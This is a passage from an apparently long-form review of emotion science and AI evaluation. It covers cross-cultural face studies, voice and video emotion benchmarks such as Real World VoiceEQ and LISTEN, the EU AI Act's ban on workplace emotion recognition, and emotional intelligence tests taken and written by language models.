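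The comparison between countries gave the basic emotion view some of its best support. When the researchers applied a model trained on US expressions to Japanese faces, the correlation between predicted and reported experience was only 0.01. After they adjusted for how strongly people in each country tended to move their faces, the correlation rose to 0.67, and the two countries shared 81 per cent of the variation in what expressions meant, up from 16 per cent. Japanese participants mostly made the same movements for the same feelings, but made many of them less intensely, which is close to what Ekman's idea of social rules for displaying emotion would predict. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, though each watched hundreds of videos. Japan and the United States have also exchanged films for a century, which may explain some of the similarity.

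Self-report is the only one of the three criteria that concerns what a particular person felt, but it also has problems. Cowen and colleagues couldn't estimate how consistently people would rate the same feeling twice, so nobody knows how much of the weak individual result reflects bad reporting. In their comparison of individuals, about 70 per cent of the reported experience that expressions could explain was particular to the person, which suggests that a face carries information about the person as well as the video. The instructions are a more serious problem. After people in pilot tests said they had held back their expressions, the researchers told participants: "React in a way that would allow others to understand your feelings." This makes the recordings partly a performance for an observer, and Cowen and colleagues acknowledge they can't say how spontaneous the reactions were. The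 participants also watched alone with a webcam running, and most people don't get angry under those conditions.

Cowen and colleagues disagree with Barrett about how emotions are organised and how much cultures share, but neither side's evidence supports reading one person's feeling from one picture of a face with much confidence, which is what matters most for emotion tests. Cowen and colleagues say that individual differences in their data count against versions of the basic emotion view that treat facial movements as diagnostic of emotional states.

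### What carries over to other tests

Some of this critique applies only to faces. People scowl in about 30 per cent of instances of anger, actors convey fear in many ways, and a single reaction predicts average experience poorly. These findings concern how facial movements relate to feelings, so they give no reason to distrust a written test, in which a story can state outright that a woman wanted a job and lost it through a colleague's lie. They also don't automatically apply to voices, and claims about voices need separate evidence.

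The argument about answer keys applies to any test that scores people or models by their choice of emotion words, even if the test shows no faces. Suppose an item says that Maya's sister phones to tell her she has won the scholarship they both applied for, and the options for Maya's feeling are joy, anger, fear and disgust. Most people would pick joy. If they had to answer in their own words, some of them would say envy, pride, or relief that at least one of the sisters got it. The list of options provides the concept of joy and leaves out these alternatives, just as it did for the scowl. Joy is also the only pleasant option, so a model that knows only that scholarships are good news will get full marks.

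Test writers can fix part of this problem. They can offer joy, pride and relief together, so that valence alone no longer identifies the answer, as Gendron and colleagues did with their matched photographs. They can let models answer in their own words, though they must then decide which synonyms to accept. They can also keep the full distribution of human answers and check whether a model predicts, for example, that 60 people in a hundred would say joy and 25 would say envy. All three changes improve the test of the labelling claim. Passing such a test would show detailed knowledge of a culture's emotion concepts, but test writers would still need to check the model's answers against the reports of real people in Maya's position.

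## Voice and video benchmarks

Voice and video benchmarks test whether a model uses information that a transcript leaves out. Suppose Maya's sister tells her the news about the scholarship over the phone, and Maya says "That's wonderful." A transcript would contain only the words, but in a recording a listener could also hear whether Maya said them at once and brightly, or after a long pause in a flat voice. Most people would probably hear disappointment in the second version. The critique of face tests applies directly to these benchmarks, because the correct answer usually comes from people who listened or watched and then chose a label or a rating.

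The main example is Real World VoiceEQ, which Hume AI released in July 2026. Alan Cowen, who led the webcam study of faces and feelings, founded Hume in 2021 after running Google's affective computing team, according to Aegis Ventures' *Dr. Alan Cowen, PhD*. He is a leading defender of the view that faces and voices carry detailed information about emotion. Hume also sells evaluations and, on its *Real World VoiceEQ Bench* page, invites developers to have their own models tested. The company therefore gains if customers believe that voices carry emotion and that most systems miss it.

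A second possible conflict of interest involves Google, whose Gemini models lead several of the benchmark's rankings. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reports that Cowen left for Google DeepMind in January 2026 as part of a licensing agreement. Cowen is not an author of the technical report, and the listeners didn't know which system they were hearing, so favouritism in the ratings is unlikely, although Hume's researchers chose the tasks.

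### What listeners rated

The technical report, by Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, divides the benchmark into four parts.

| Part | What the system does | Systems | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | Reads text aloud | 31 | 785,679 listener ratings |
| Speech-to-speech | Holds a spoken conversation | 15 | 48,053 listener ratings |
| Speech understanding | Labels or compares recordings | 18 | Existing labels, mostly from people |
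| Speech recognition | Writes down what someone said | 40 | Transcripts that people corrected |

Hume paid its listeners, who were mainly English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), Hume's announcement on the AI site Hugging Face, calls them "trained", but the technical report mentions only instructions and filters for language and location. At least three people rated each clip, usually on a five-point scale.

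The text-to-speech ratings covered seven qualities: acting, expressiveness, reliability with text such as drug names and booking numbers, stability across languages, stability over long passages, sound quality, and voice identity (whether a voice still sounds like the same person when it whispers or shouts). Gemini 3.1 Flash led on acting (3.97 out of 5) and expressiveness (3.64), while Fish Audio S2 and Cartesia Sonic 3.5 tied for first on voice identity (3.53). No system ranked in the top five on all seven. Some systems kept a steady voice but produced only weak versions of the laughs and gasps in their instructions.

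Listeners' opinions are the right standard for scoring emotion in a synthetic voice. If an audiobook narrator should sound frightened, the voice succeeds when listeners hear fear, even if nobody feels it. Barrett's objection to reading feelings from expressions applies only when a system has to judge a person's feelings from their speech.

### The hesitant "yes"

In an example from Hume's announcement, a bank's voice agent asks a customer whether they recognise a suspicious transaction. A confident "Yes" probably means they do, but a hesitant "…yes…" may come from someone who is guessing or being told what to say by a fraudster on another line. Both answers have the same transcript, so an agent that works only from the words has to treat them alike.

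The speech-to-speech part has 50 scenarios. In some, a caller agrees to something important while sounding hesitant, afraid, angry, confused or reluctant, and listeners judge whether the agent understood the tone. Ayllon and colleagues call this emotion alignment. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 3.76 on it and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 3.74.

Each system received the same scenarios as audio and as a transcript, to test whether sound made a difference. On ten scripted scenarios, ten of the 15 systems did better with audio and five did worse. On nine scenarios that were more naturalistic, four did better, ten did worse and one stayed the same. Nine systems gained from audio on one set and lost on the other. GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points on both sets, while audio made almost no difference to the three Gemini systems on either. The two leaders are nearly tied on emotion alignment, but Gemini's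 replies were about as good from the transcript alone.

Another dimension, emotion understanding, covers how well an agent responds to emotionally ambiguous speech. A system from Inworld led with 3.36, and one from Deepgram came third with 3.28. The Deepgram system transcribes the caller's speech before a language model, GPT-4o, writes the reply, so GPT-4o never receives the caller's tone. Because this system still came within 0.08 points of the lead, the score can't mainly measure listening. Ayllon and colleagues warn that the score doesn't establish whether audio helps.

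The study concludes that some systems remain "largely transcript-driven". That is plausible, but 19 scenarios without significance tests can't show how many systems this describes or how strongly. A system that receives audio can also mishear words, and the resulting loss may hide a gain from hearing tone. Mishearing depends on emotion too. The ten leading transcription systems all made more errors on joyful or laughing speech than on angry or frightened speech.

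An agent doesn't necessarily need to name the customer's emotion to handle the hesitant "yes" well. "Are you sure? I can wait while you check" suits a customer who is afraid, confused or distracted. So the helping claim could be true of a system that labels emotions badly.

### Naming an emotion and comparing two voices

The speech-understanding part tests labelling directly. In one task, a model is given a clip and must pick its main emotion from 48 categories. The best model matched the existing label on 22.7 per cent of 150 clips. In another task, the model must pick which of two clips expresses a given emotion more strongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 88.5 per cent of the time. Correcting for guessing, as with the Hadza results, lowers these scores to about 21 and 77 per cent.

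Part of the difference arises because the long list contains many near-synonyms and a close answer earns no credit. No panel of listeners took the same test, so it is unclear how far 22.7 per cent is below what a second human listener would score.

The comparison task may also be easier because a model can often pick the angrier clip by arousal alone, as with the unmatched photographs shown to the Hadza. Testing it on pairs with similar arousal, such as an angry voice and a terrified one, would show whether it recognizes anger specifically.

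Psychologists disagree about whether human listeners can identify emotions from tone of voice alone. In 1996 Rainer Banse and Klaus Scherer analysed actors' vocal portrayals of 14 emotions and found that acoustic measurements reflected the kind of emotion as well as its intensity. In 2019 Alan Cowen, Petri Laukka and colleagues played 2,519 speech samples, by 100 actors from five cultures, to listeners in the United States and India. Listeners in both countries distinguished at least 12 kinds of emotion, and emotion categories explained their judgements better than broad features such as valence. The categories shaded into one another, which doesn't fit a theory of a few sharply separate emotions.

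Some of the evidence on the other side comes from the Himba, a people of north-western Namibia. In 2014 Gendron, Barrett and colleagues played Himba listeners vocal sounds made by Westerners and asked them to describe the sounds in their own words. The listeners rarely used the expected emotion words, though they did distinguish pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones and, to a lesser extent, activated from calm ones. Disa Sauter, Ekman and colleagues had reported in 2010 that Himba and English listeners recognised each other's sounds for the basic emotions, but listeners in that study heard a story and chose which of two sounds matched it.

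In 2015, Sauter's team reported that their listeners had chosen the correct sound even when both sounds had the same valence. Gendron's team replied the same year that those listeners first had to explain the story's emotion in their own words, which may have taught them the distinction the test was supposed to measure.

Both sides agree that voices convey valence, and there is good evidence that people who share a culture also hear finer distinctions. But these studies mostly use performed speech or sounds, and their answer keys record either the emotion the performer meant to portray or the one listeners heard. They therefore provide little evidence of how well tone reveals the feelings of a person who isn't performing.

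### Where automated raters differ from listeners

Human ratings are expensive, so developers would like models to judge voices instead. Ayllon and colleagues compared seven models' judgments of the text-to-speech clips with those of their human listeners. The models agreed most with people when there was a stated answer to check, such as whether a voice read back the right number or pronounced a word correctly in context.

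Ratings of expressiveness correlated at 0.47 on average, but the correlation fell to 0.25 without the tests that named the intended emotion or used a text that made it obvious. Agreement was also poor on acting, sound quality and voice identity. The result for voice identity is unsurprising, because the best general-purpose model correctly judged whether two clips had the same speaker only 69.0 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent for TitaNet, a specialised program.

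*AEQ-Bench* (2026), which tests empathy in models that handle sound, also found that model judges diverged significantly from people on emotional tone. But *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, by Chiang, Wang and colleagues, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human judges about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Both findings could be right, because if people agree only loosely about a voice, a model can match their level of agreement and still correlate weakly with them. One of the two tasks in the Chiang and Wang study also involved following a stated style instruction, and Hume's model judges did well on that kind of task too.

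### When words and tone conflict

Many recordings can't show whether a model uses the sound of a voice, because the words alone reveal the emotion, as when a man shouts "I'm furious with you". A test can avoid this by using four recordings of the same neutral sentence, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken angrily, sadly, happily and fearfully. A model that uses only the words has the same input each time, so it can't tell the recordings apart and will average 25 per cent over many such sets. A model that reliably scores higher must be using the sound.

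Test items in which the words and tone conflict are even more informative, because wrong answers can also indicate which cue the model used. If someone says "Oh, great" in a disgusted voice, a model that answers "happiness" has probably relied on the words.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used both designs in a benchmark of 7,939 questions called LISTEN. They compared each score with what the model would get if it gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to clips at random. If *p*ᵢ is how often the model gives answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of clips for which that answer is correct, this baseline is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ. For example, if 40 per cent of the clips are sad and 60 per cent are angry, a model that answers "sad" 70 per cent of the time and "angry" 30 per cent would get 0.28 + 0.18, or 46 per cent, without hearing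 anything.

When the words were neutral, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion from audio in 34.9 per cent of cases, against a baseline of 12.8, so it clearly got some information from the sound. On sarcastic clips, where words and tone conflict, it scored 36.9 per cent from audio and 42.6 per cent with a transcript added. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 39.0 per cent. On wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs, the best model reached 22.7 per cent, and the same strategy would have scored 32.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen". These were 2025 models, and later ones may well do better.

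Hume's researchers used a related method to test for memorisation. They silenced names and numbers in recordings from a public benchmark and checked whether transcription models wrote the missing words anyway. Some did, and across four such checks, most of the 11 models showed signs of overfitting to the benchmark.

A model that got every conflict item right would show that it uses sound and doesn't rely on the words alone. But the answer key for the acted recordings is the emotion each actor set out to perform, and for the sarcastic clips, which come from television comedies, it is what annotators took the delivery to imply. The model would therefore have learned how performers signal an emotion such as anger and how audiences interpret it.

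A bank customer might sound hesitant because of a poor line, a second language or a habit of speaking slowly. To test the inference claim, the bank would need an outside criterion, such as how sure customers later said they had been, or whether the transaction proved fraudulent.

*EmoNet-Voice* (2025) relies entirely on listeners' judgments. All of its voices are synthetic, and its benchmark consists of about 4,700 clips on which three psychology experts all agreed, using 40 emotion categories. Synthetic voices allow the benchmark to include shame and pain without recording anyone who is suffering. But because no speaker felt the emotion, the benchmark can test only whether a model's labels match the experts' labels.

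### Adding a moving face

A video benchmark adds facial movement to the voice. *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 13 tasks drawn from existing datasets. Some of the clips show performances, such as actors speaking and singing set sentences in a given emotion, or scenes from television comedies. Others are more spontaneous, such as videos of people giving their opinions.

Three graduate students with research experience in emotion and computing checked every clip, and Hu and colleagues kept only those where the students' majority label matched the original. The researchers acknowledge that this filter favours reliable labels over ambiguity. It also removes many of the moments when reading a person takes skill, such as a smile that half the observers find polite and half find bitter. The researchers describe a substantial gap between models and people, but their results tables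 contain no human score. The students' majority would automatically score 100 per cent on the clips that were kept, so a model's distance from 100 doesn't measure how far it falls short of ordinary viewers.

On the revised benchmark, Gemini 3.0 Pro came first with an average score of 70.5 and GPT-5.2 second with 66.5, compared with 25.4 for random answers. A small part of these averages comes from explanations of why people laughed. Another language model graded those explanations, and its grades correlated at only 0.40 with people's grades.

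GPT-5.2 came second even though it received only images and text, with no sound. It still scored 59.4 per cent on the speech emotion recognition task, which has eight options. Qwen2-Audio, a small model that received the sound but no pictures, scored 71.7 per cent on the same task, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 72.1 per cent with both. This is probably because the actors expressed the same emotion in their faces and voices, so a model can do fairly well with either, even without hearing any speech. Clips in which face and voice disagree would show which one a model relies on, just as conflicting words and tone do.

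### The European ban

The doubts about faces and voices also appear in the European Union's AI Act, which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. DATUREX's *Recital 44* reproduces the Act's explanation, which refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems because the expression of emotion varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings, which correspond to the three criteria in the 2019 review of facial evidence.

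The other reason for the ban, and the main one according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, is the unequal power between employers and workers, or schools and students. Under the examples in CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a call centre may track its customers' emotions by voice but not its staff's. The science alone couldn't explain this difference, because emotion is no easier to read in a customer's voice than in an employee's.

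The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as face images, voice recordings and typing rhythm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines distinguish an expression from the emotion behind it. A system may note that a job candidate is smiling but may not conclude that the candidate is happy (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The Act treats a raised voice or a whisper in the same way.

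The ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text. An employer could scan staff emails for anger without breaching it, and apparently the transcript of a call too, but not the recording. The exemption follows from the definition of biometric data, not from any claim in the recital that software infers emotion more accurately from text. Other laws, such as data protection law, may still restrict the practice.

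The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). Emotion recognition from biometric data in other settings is legal but counts as high-risk, so it is subject to extra obligations. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). The new date for stand-alone biometric systems is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The postponement does not affect the ban.

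For now, the AI Act lets a bank in the EU use an agent that listens for fear in how a customer says "yes", but bars it from monitoring its own staff that way. Data protection law may still prohibit both. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had breached the EU's General Data Protection Regulation by using AI to recognise emotions in the voices of customers and employees.

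## Emotional intelligence tests taken by people and models

Psychologists wrote emotional intelligence tests to find out which people reason better about emotions. Most of the items are short stories with a list of possible answers, so anyone can paste them into a chatbot. Stories can also state what happened to a person and what the person wanted, and the lack of this information is the main weakness of face and voice tests. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six language models in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. The models scored 81 per cent on average, compared with 56 per cent for people in earlier studies.

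### The five tests and their answer keys

In two of the tests, the test-taker identifies what a character feels. The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) has 42 items of two or three sentences, most of which end with a choice of five emotion words. Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts based the test on an appraisal theory by the psychologist Ira Roseman, in which each of 17 emotions has its own pattern of appraisals. They wrote each story to fit one of these patterns, and the correct answer is the emotion with that pattern.

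The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) has 20 longer stories about people who feel two emotions, either together or one after the other. In one, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. She feels like dancing before it starts, her heart beats faster when the singer appears, and she wants the moment to last for ever. The test-taker chooses from pairs such as "happiness and pleasure", "joy and happiness" and "joy and pride". The answer key comes from theory and from research on which bodily reactions, expressions and urges go with each emotion.

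In the other three tests, test-takers choose how to handle an emotion. The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) has 44 items, each with four possible actions, and experts decided which action is the most effective. The last two tests are parts of the workplace-based Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo). In the regulation part, test-takers imagine feeling an emotion, such as irritation with their boss, and pick two of four thoughts. Under psychologists' classification of coping strategies, two of the thoughts are helpful, such as accepting the situation, and two are unhelpful, such as blaming someone else. In the management part, a colleague or client is upset, and the test-taker chooses from five actions, which range from avoiding the problem to working on it together. The scoring is based on a theory of conflict management, in which the best action depends on the circumstances.

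The characters are invented, so none of the five keys depends on what anyone felt. Four come mainly from theories and one from experts.

### What the human averages can bear

Schlegel and colleagues ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025 on ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, ten times each. Every model scored above the human average on every test. The companies have since replaced all six models with stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

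The human average of 56 per cent comes from the studies that introduced the tests, published between 2008 and 2019. In those studies, Australian undergraduates took the STEU and STEM. For another part of their research, Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests to 467 new participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, whose scores provide a second comparison.

| Test | Six models | People in earlier studies | New participants |
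|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| STEM | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| GECo regulation | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| GECo management | 75% | 45% | 54% |
| Average | 81% | 56% | 62% |

With the new participants, the models still lead clearly, but by 19 points instead of 25. Most of the change comes from the STEM. The new participants took short versions of the STEM and STEU, with fewer than half of the items, so the comparisons on these two tests are rough.

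The 30-point gap on the GECo regulation test probably reflects both a difference in knowledge and a difference in how people and models interpreted the question. Each helpful thought is worth half a point, and two thoughts picked at random include one helpful thought on average, so guessing yields 50 per cent. The human averages of 56 and 54 per cent are barely higher. Adults presumably know more than that about which thoughts help, and the wording of the test may explain their low scores. People are told to choose the thoughts that best reflect what they would think in the situation. In one item, a boss complains that you neglected your other projects while you finished an important one. Someone may know that it would help to remember the client's praise, but lose half a point by honestly answering that they would think the boss is always unfair. A model has no such habits to report and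 can simply pick the thoughts that psychologists recommend.

Schlegel and colleagues argue that people often know more about handling emotions than they use when they are tired, busy or in a bad mood, while a model can apply its knowledge every time. They conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions, but leave open whether a model can share anyone's feelings.

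Memorisation could also have raised the scores. The full item lists of the STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends are available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the models' lead over the earlier samples was largest on the two GECo tests, and copyright prevents researchers from printing the regulation items, although it doesn't reliably keep text out of training data.

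In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* (2024), Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by testing GPT-4 on the Russian version of the MSCEIT, the test that Mayer, Salovey and Caruso built for their four-branch model. They reasoned that a model trained on less Russian text was less likely to have seen the answers. The average person scores 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Over three runs, GPT-4 scored 117 to 128 for understanding emotions, 103 to 110 for managing them, and only 85 to 88 for using them, which includes choosing the mood that would help with a task. Vzorin and colleagues say that GPT-4 was seeing the questions for the first time, but they could not check its training data.

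### ChatGPT-4 as a test writer

Schlegel and colleagues considered writing new questions a stricter test of a model's knowledge than answering existing ones, because a model can't write a new question by remembering the answer to an old one. ChatGPT-4 first took each of the five tests, and the researchers gave it the correct answers to the items it had got wrong. They then asked it to write new items and decide the correct answers, which produced 105 items. To check that these weren't paraphrases, the researchers had 434 people compare the new stories with the originals. Thirteen of the new stories were rated at least 5 out of 7 for similarity to an original, though even these usually differed in the details.

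The 467 participants each took one original test and ChatGPT-4's version of it, without knowing that a model had written one of them. On average they scored 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new versions, which Schlegel and colleagues found statistically equivalent. But scores on some individual tests differed widely, in both directions. ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM was much too easy, with an average score of 93 per cent against 69 on the original, while its version of GEMOK-Blends was much harder, with 47 per cent against 68.

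On some of the new GEMOK items, only a few people chose the answer that ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. Either most people misunderstood those stories or ChatGPT-4 marked the wrong answer, and the scores can't show which. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that a model can write a first draft of a test but can't replace the trials used to remove bad items.

A new item can test something slightly different from the original it most resembles. One original STEU item describes, in the abstract, a person who reaches a goal through their own actions, and the test-taker has to work out the emotion from the event alone. In the most similar new story, Chris feels "a wave of contentment" as he looks at artwork he has spent weeks perfecting. Because the story already names a feeling, it is closer to a question about synonyms.

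### One item solved in two ways

*On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* (Hendel and Brysbaert, 2026) reprints a typical item from the STEU: "An irritating neighbour of Eve's moves to another state." The test-taker chooses whether Eve is most likely to feel regret, hope, relief, sadness or joy.

Someone who reasons by appraisal begins with what Eve wants. She presumably wants the irritation to stop, so the move is good for her, which rules out sadness and regret. Hope doesn't fit either, because it concerns things that may still happen and the neighbour's move is certain. That leaves joy and relief. In Roseman's theory, joy comes from gaining something wanted and relief from escaping something unwanted. Eve has escaped an irritating neighbour, so the answer is relief.

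A program could also find the answer without representing Eve, what she wants or how the move affects her. Suppose it searches a large collection of texts for passages that contain "irritating" and a phrase such as "moved away" or "finally left". In 1,000 such passages, to use invented numbers, "relief" appears 600 times, "joy" 150, "sadness" 120, "hope" 80 and "regret" 50. The program picks "relief" because it is the most common.

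Both methods earn one point. A test score only counts correct answers, so it can't be used to distinguish two methods that choose the same answers throughout a test. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't help. In another STEU item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options are the same five emotions. Appraisal leads to relief again, and so does the habit of answering "relief" whenever an unpleasant person leaves.

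The two methods give different answers if the story changes what Eve wants. Suppose she is writing a novel about the neighbour and still needs material. She has then lost something she wanted, so sadness is the best of the five answers by appraisal, but relief is still the best by word counts. Researchers have begun to test models with altered stories like this one.

Language models are far more sophisticated than this word-counting program, and may use something between the two methods or unlike either. Schlegel and colleagues found that models tended to do better on the questions that more people got right, with a correlation of 0.46, and suggested that people and models may use the clues in the stories in similar ways. But a system that had only learned which words people put together would also tend to do better on the obvious stories. Asking a model to explain its answers doesn't settle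 how it reached them. Vzorin and colleagues examined 19 correct answers from GPT-4, and psychologists judged the explanations for five of them to be meaningless.

People can take shortcuts too. A person who has often heard "good riddance" may answer without considering Eve's goals. It is therefore also unclear what a high score shows about a person, but psychologists can investigate this by checking what else high scorers are good at.

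### What the tests measure in people

Psychologists can ask people how well they read emotions or test them on it. In 2019, Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld combined 85 studies that had done both and found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's self-ratings and their test scores. They concluded that people don't know how well they read emotions. Hendel and Brysbaert considered another possibility, that the tests measure something other than skill with emotions.

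In one study, 227 native English speakers aged 30 to 60 spent about an hour and a half on tests and questionnaires. Four of the tests concerned emotions. Two showed photographs of actors' eyes. One of these offered six basic emotion words as options, and the other offered a different set of four words for each picture. A third test used short video clips, with sound, of actors expressing 14 emotions. The fourth was a 25-item version of the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU). The participants also took tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, with questions such as what "al dente" means. In the questionnaires, they described their own empathy, friendships, loneliness, social confidence and satisfaction with life, whether they preferred jobs that involve people, and how much they enjoyed reading.

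The four emotion tests correlated with one another, which suggests that they share some skill, but they also clustered with tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. When Hendel and Brysbaert repeated the analysis on 500 simulated datasets, the emotion tests and the vocabulary test each stayed in this cluster in at least 99 per cent of them. The emotion tests didn't correlate with people's descriptions of their empathy or social lives, except that people who did better on the video test tended to be somewhat less confident socially, with a correlation of −0.30.

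Difficult answer words can't fully explain the link with vocabulary, because one of the eye tests uses only six everyday words, such as "anger" and "fear", and it still fell in the same cluster. Hendel and Brysbaert remark that this test may have failed as a measure of emotional intelligence but could be a promising part of an ordinary intelligence test.

Measurement error weakens correlations, and answers to the STEU's items were only moderately consistent with one another in this sample, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the usual formula, though, that much error would only reduce a true correlation of 0.4 with a good questionnaire to about 0.3.

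Hendel and Brysbaert admit other limits. All the measures of social life were self-descriptions, so people's misjudgements of their own social skills could hide a real link. They tested people online, used short performances by actors, and didn't test how well people manage emotions, which may matter more in daily life than recognising them. Their statistical model of how the abilities relate fitted the data only moderately well.

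The test format may also have produced some of the clustering. The emotion, vocabulary and knowledge tests all have right and wrong answers, while the questionnaires ask people for opinions about themselves. A test that asks participants to pick real authors' names from a list also clustered with the emotion tests. Hendel and Brysbaert take this to mean that knowing authors is part of general knowledge, but we would also expect it if tests with right answers tend to cluster regardless of subject. The study can't fully separate these explanations.

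A better criterion would be people's behaviour. Hendel and Brysbaert describe a 2026 study by Kyle McLean and colleagues, who tested how well police officers recognised emotions in body-camera clips and counted the incidents involving force that each officer was part of over 18 months. Officers who recognised emotions better were involved in fewer of these incidents. The link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the officers' shifts and precincts, so the better scorers may have had quieter assignments. The study also didn't include an intelligence test, so it couldn't show whether skill with emotions predicted anything beyond what general ability did.

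Schlegel and colleagues' human data also show some overlap with vocabulary. In their five studies, scores on the original tests correlated at 0.32 on average with another emotional intelligence test and at 0.24 with a vocabulary test. An emotional intelligence test should correlate more strongly with other such tests than with vocabulary, and these did, but the difference was small.

### The Eyes Test and the defence of emotional intelligence

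The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test shows photographs of people's eyes and asks which of four words best fits each one. According to Hendel and Brysbaert, Wendy Higgins and colleagues searched 1,461 articles that used the test and found that only 37 per cent reported any evidence of its validity. That evidence was often weak, because the test's items didn't agree well with one another or didn't measure a single skill. In a reply, Murphy and Judith Hall argued that agreement with other tests matters most, and calculated that the Eyes Test correlates at about 0.4 with other tests of emotion recognition.

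This agreement suggests that the Eyes Test measures something stable, but emotion tests would also agree with one another if they all depend partly on vocabulary and general ability. A vocabulary test could help separate these causes. In large studies, women score about 0.2 standard deviations higher than men on the Eyes Test, and researchers have used this as evidence that it measures empathy. Hendel and Brysbaert point out that women are also more familiar with the test's emotion words, by 0.35 standard deviations, so word knowledge could explain the difference in scores.

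Defenders of emotional intelligence can accept that it is linked to general ability. In 2014, MacCann and colleagues found that emotional intelligence tests reflect general intelligence almost as strongly as tests of vocabulary or mathematical reasoning do. Mayer, Caruso, Salovey and colleagues argued in 2025 that emotional intelligence is a broad branch of intelligence, on a level with verbal, mathematical and spatial ability. They put its correlation with these other branches at about 0.6, after correcting for measurement error. People who are good with words also tend to be good at arithmetic, but nobody concludes from this that arithmetic tests measure vocabulary. An emotion test can likewise correlate with vocabulary and still measure a separate skill.

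A correlation of 0.6 means that one ability accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in the other. The remaining 64 per cent could partly reflect a distinct skill, but that skill may have nothing to do with emotional life. Mayer and colleagues hold that emotional intelligence helps to predict the quality of relationships, success at work and psychological health even after other abilities are taken into account. Hendel and Brysbaert found no such link, but they compared scores only with self-descriptions and included no tests of managing emotions. The defence therefore remains plausible, and better criteria could confirm or refute it.

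Even if the defence succeeds, it won't automatically apply to models. If people with high scores have better relationships, that may be because they notice when a friend is upset, care about it and remember it the next day. A model could get the same score without doing any of these things, so researchers would have to check separately whether its score predicts how well it treats people.

### Emotion words as part of the skill

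The link between emotion tests and vocabulary is less of a problem for constructionists, who regard learned emotion concepts as part of the skill being tested. Someone with only a vague idea of how envy differs from resentment should find it harder to tell the two apart in other people.

Delgado (2017), in *Constructing three emotion knowledge tests from the invariant measurement approach*, based three tests on an earlier version of Barrett's theory. One is explicitly a vocabulary test, in which people match each emotion word to happiness, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. The other two describe situations and offer the same five answers. One has concrete stories about named people in particular places, and the other has more abstract ones, about "a girl", for instance. Each test has 40 items. Delgado recruited 100 women and 100 men in a Spanish art museum, and all of them took all three tests.

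Delgado analysed the answers with the Rasch model, which places people and questions on a common scale. The probability that a person answers a question correctly depends only on the difference between the person's ability, *B*, and the question's difficulty, *D*:

P(correct) = e^(*B* − *D*) ÷ (1 + e^(*B* − *D*))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The average participant had an ability of 2.34, which gives an 89 per cent chance of correctly answering the average vocabulary question (difficulty 0.28). The chance is 93 per cent for the average concrete story (difficulty −0.26) and 91 per cent for the average abstract story.

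The three kinds of question didn't differ significantly in difficulty, and the items fitted a single scale reasonably well. Delgado concludes that all three draw on a person's knowledge of emotions and that researchers short of time could use them more or less interchangeably, but acknowledges that people may use different mental processes to define a word and to interpret a story.

The results fit the constructionist expectation, but they don't show that the tests measure emotion knowledge in particular. Delgado didn't test the participants' ordinary vocabulary, so the common scale could partly reflect how well they understood Spanish. The theory also doesn't obviously predict all of Hendel and Brysbaert's results. It explains why knowing the word "resentment" should help, but not why people who recognise emotions well should also know what "al dente" means. General ability, education and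 reading could account for the link with words unrelated to emotion.

A constructionist can still count a model's correct answer about Eve as evidence of emotion knowledge, even though the model learned about relief from text. That answer does not show whether the model can apply the knowledge to the woman who needs her neighbour for a novel.

### Too little context

Constructionists also object to the stories in these tests. In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue that if people construct emotions from learned concepts and the situation, then stories without context and labels that ignore culture "risk measuring the wrong construct". They want tests that follow a conversation over several turns, include voices and faces, and show how results differ between cultures. Inflection AI, which develops AI systems designed to be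 emotionally intelligent, funded the work.

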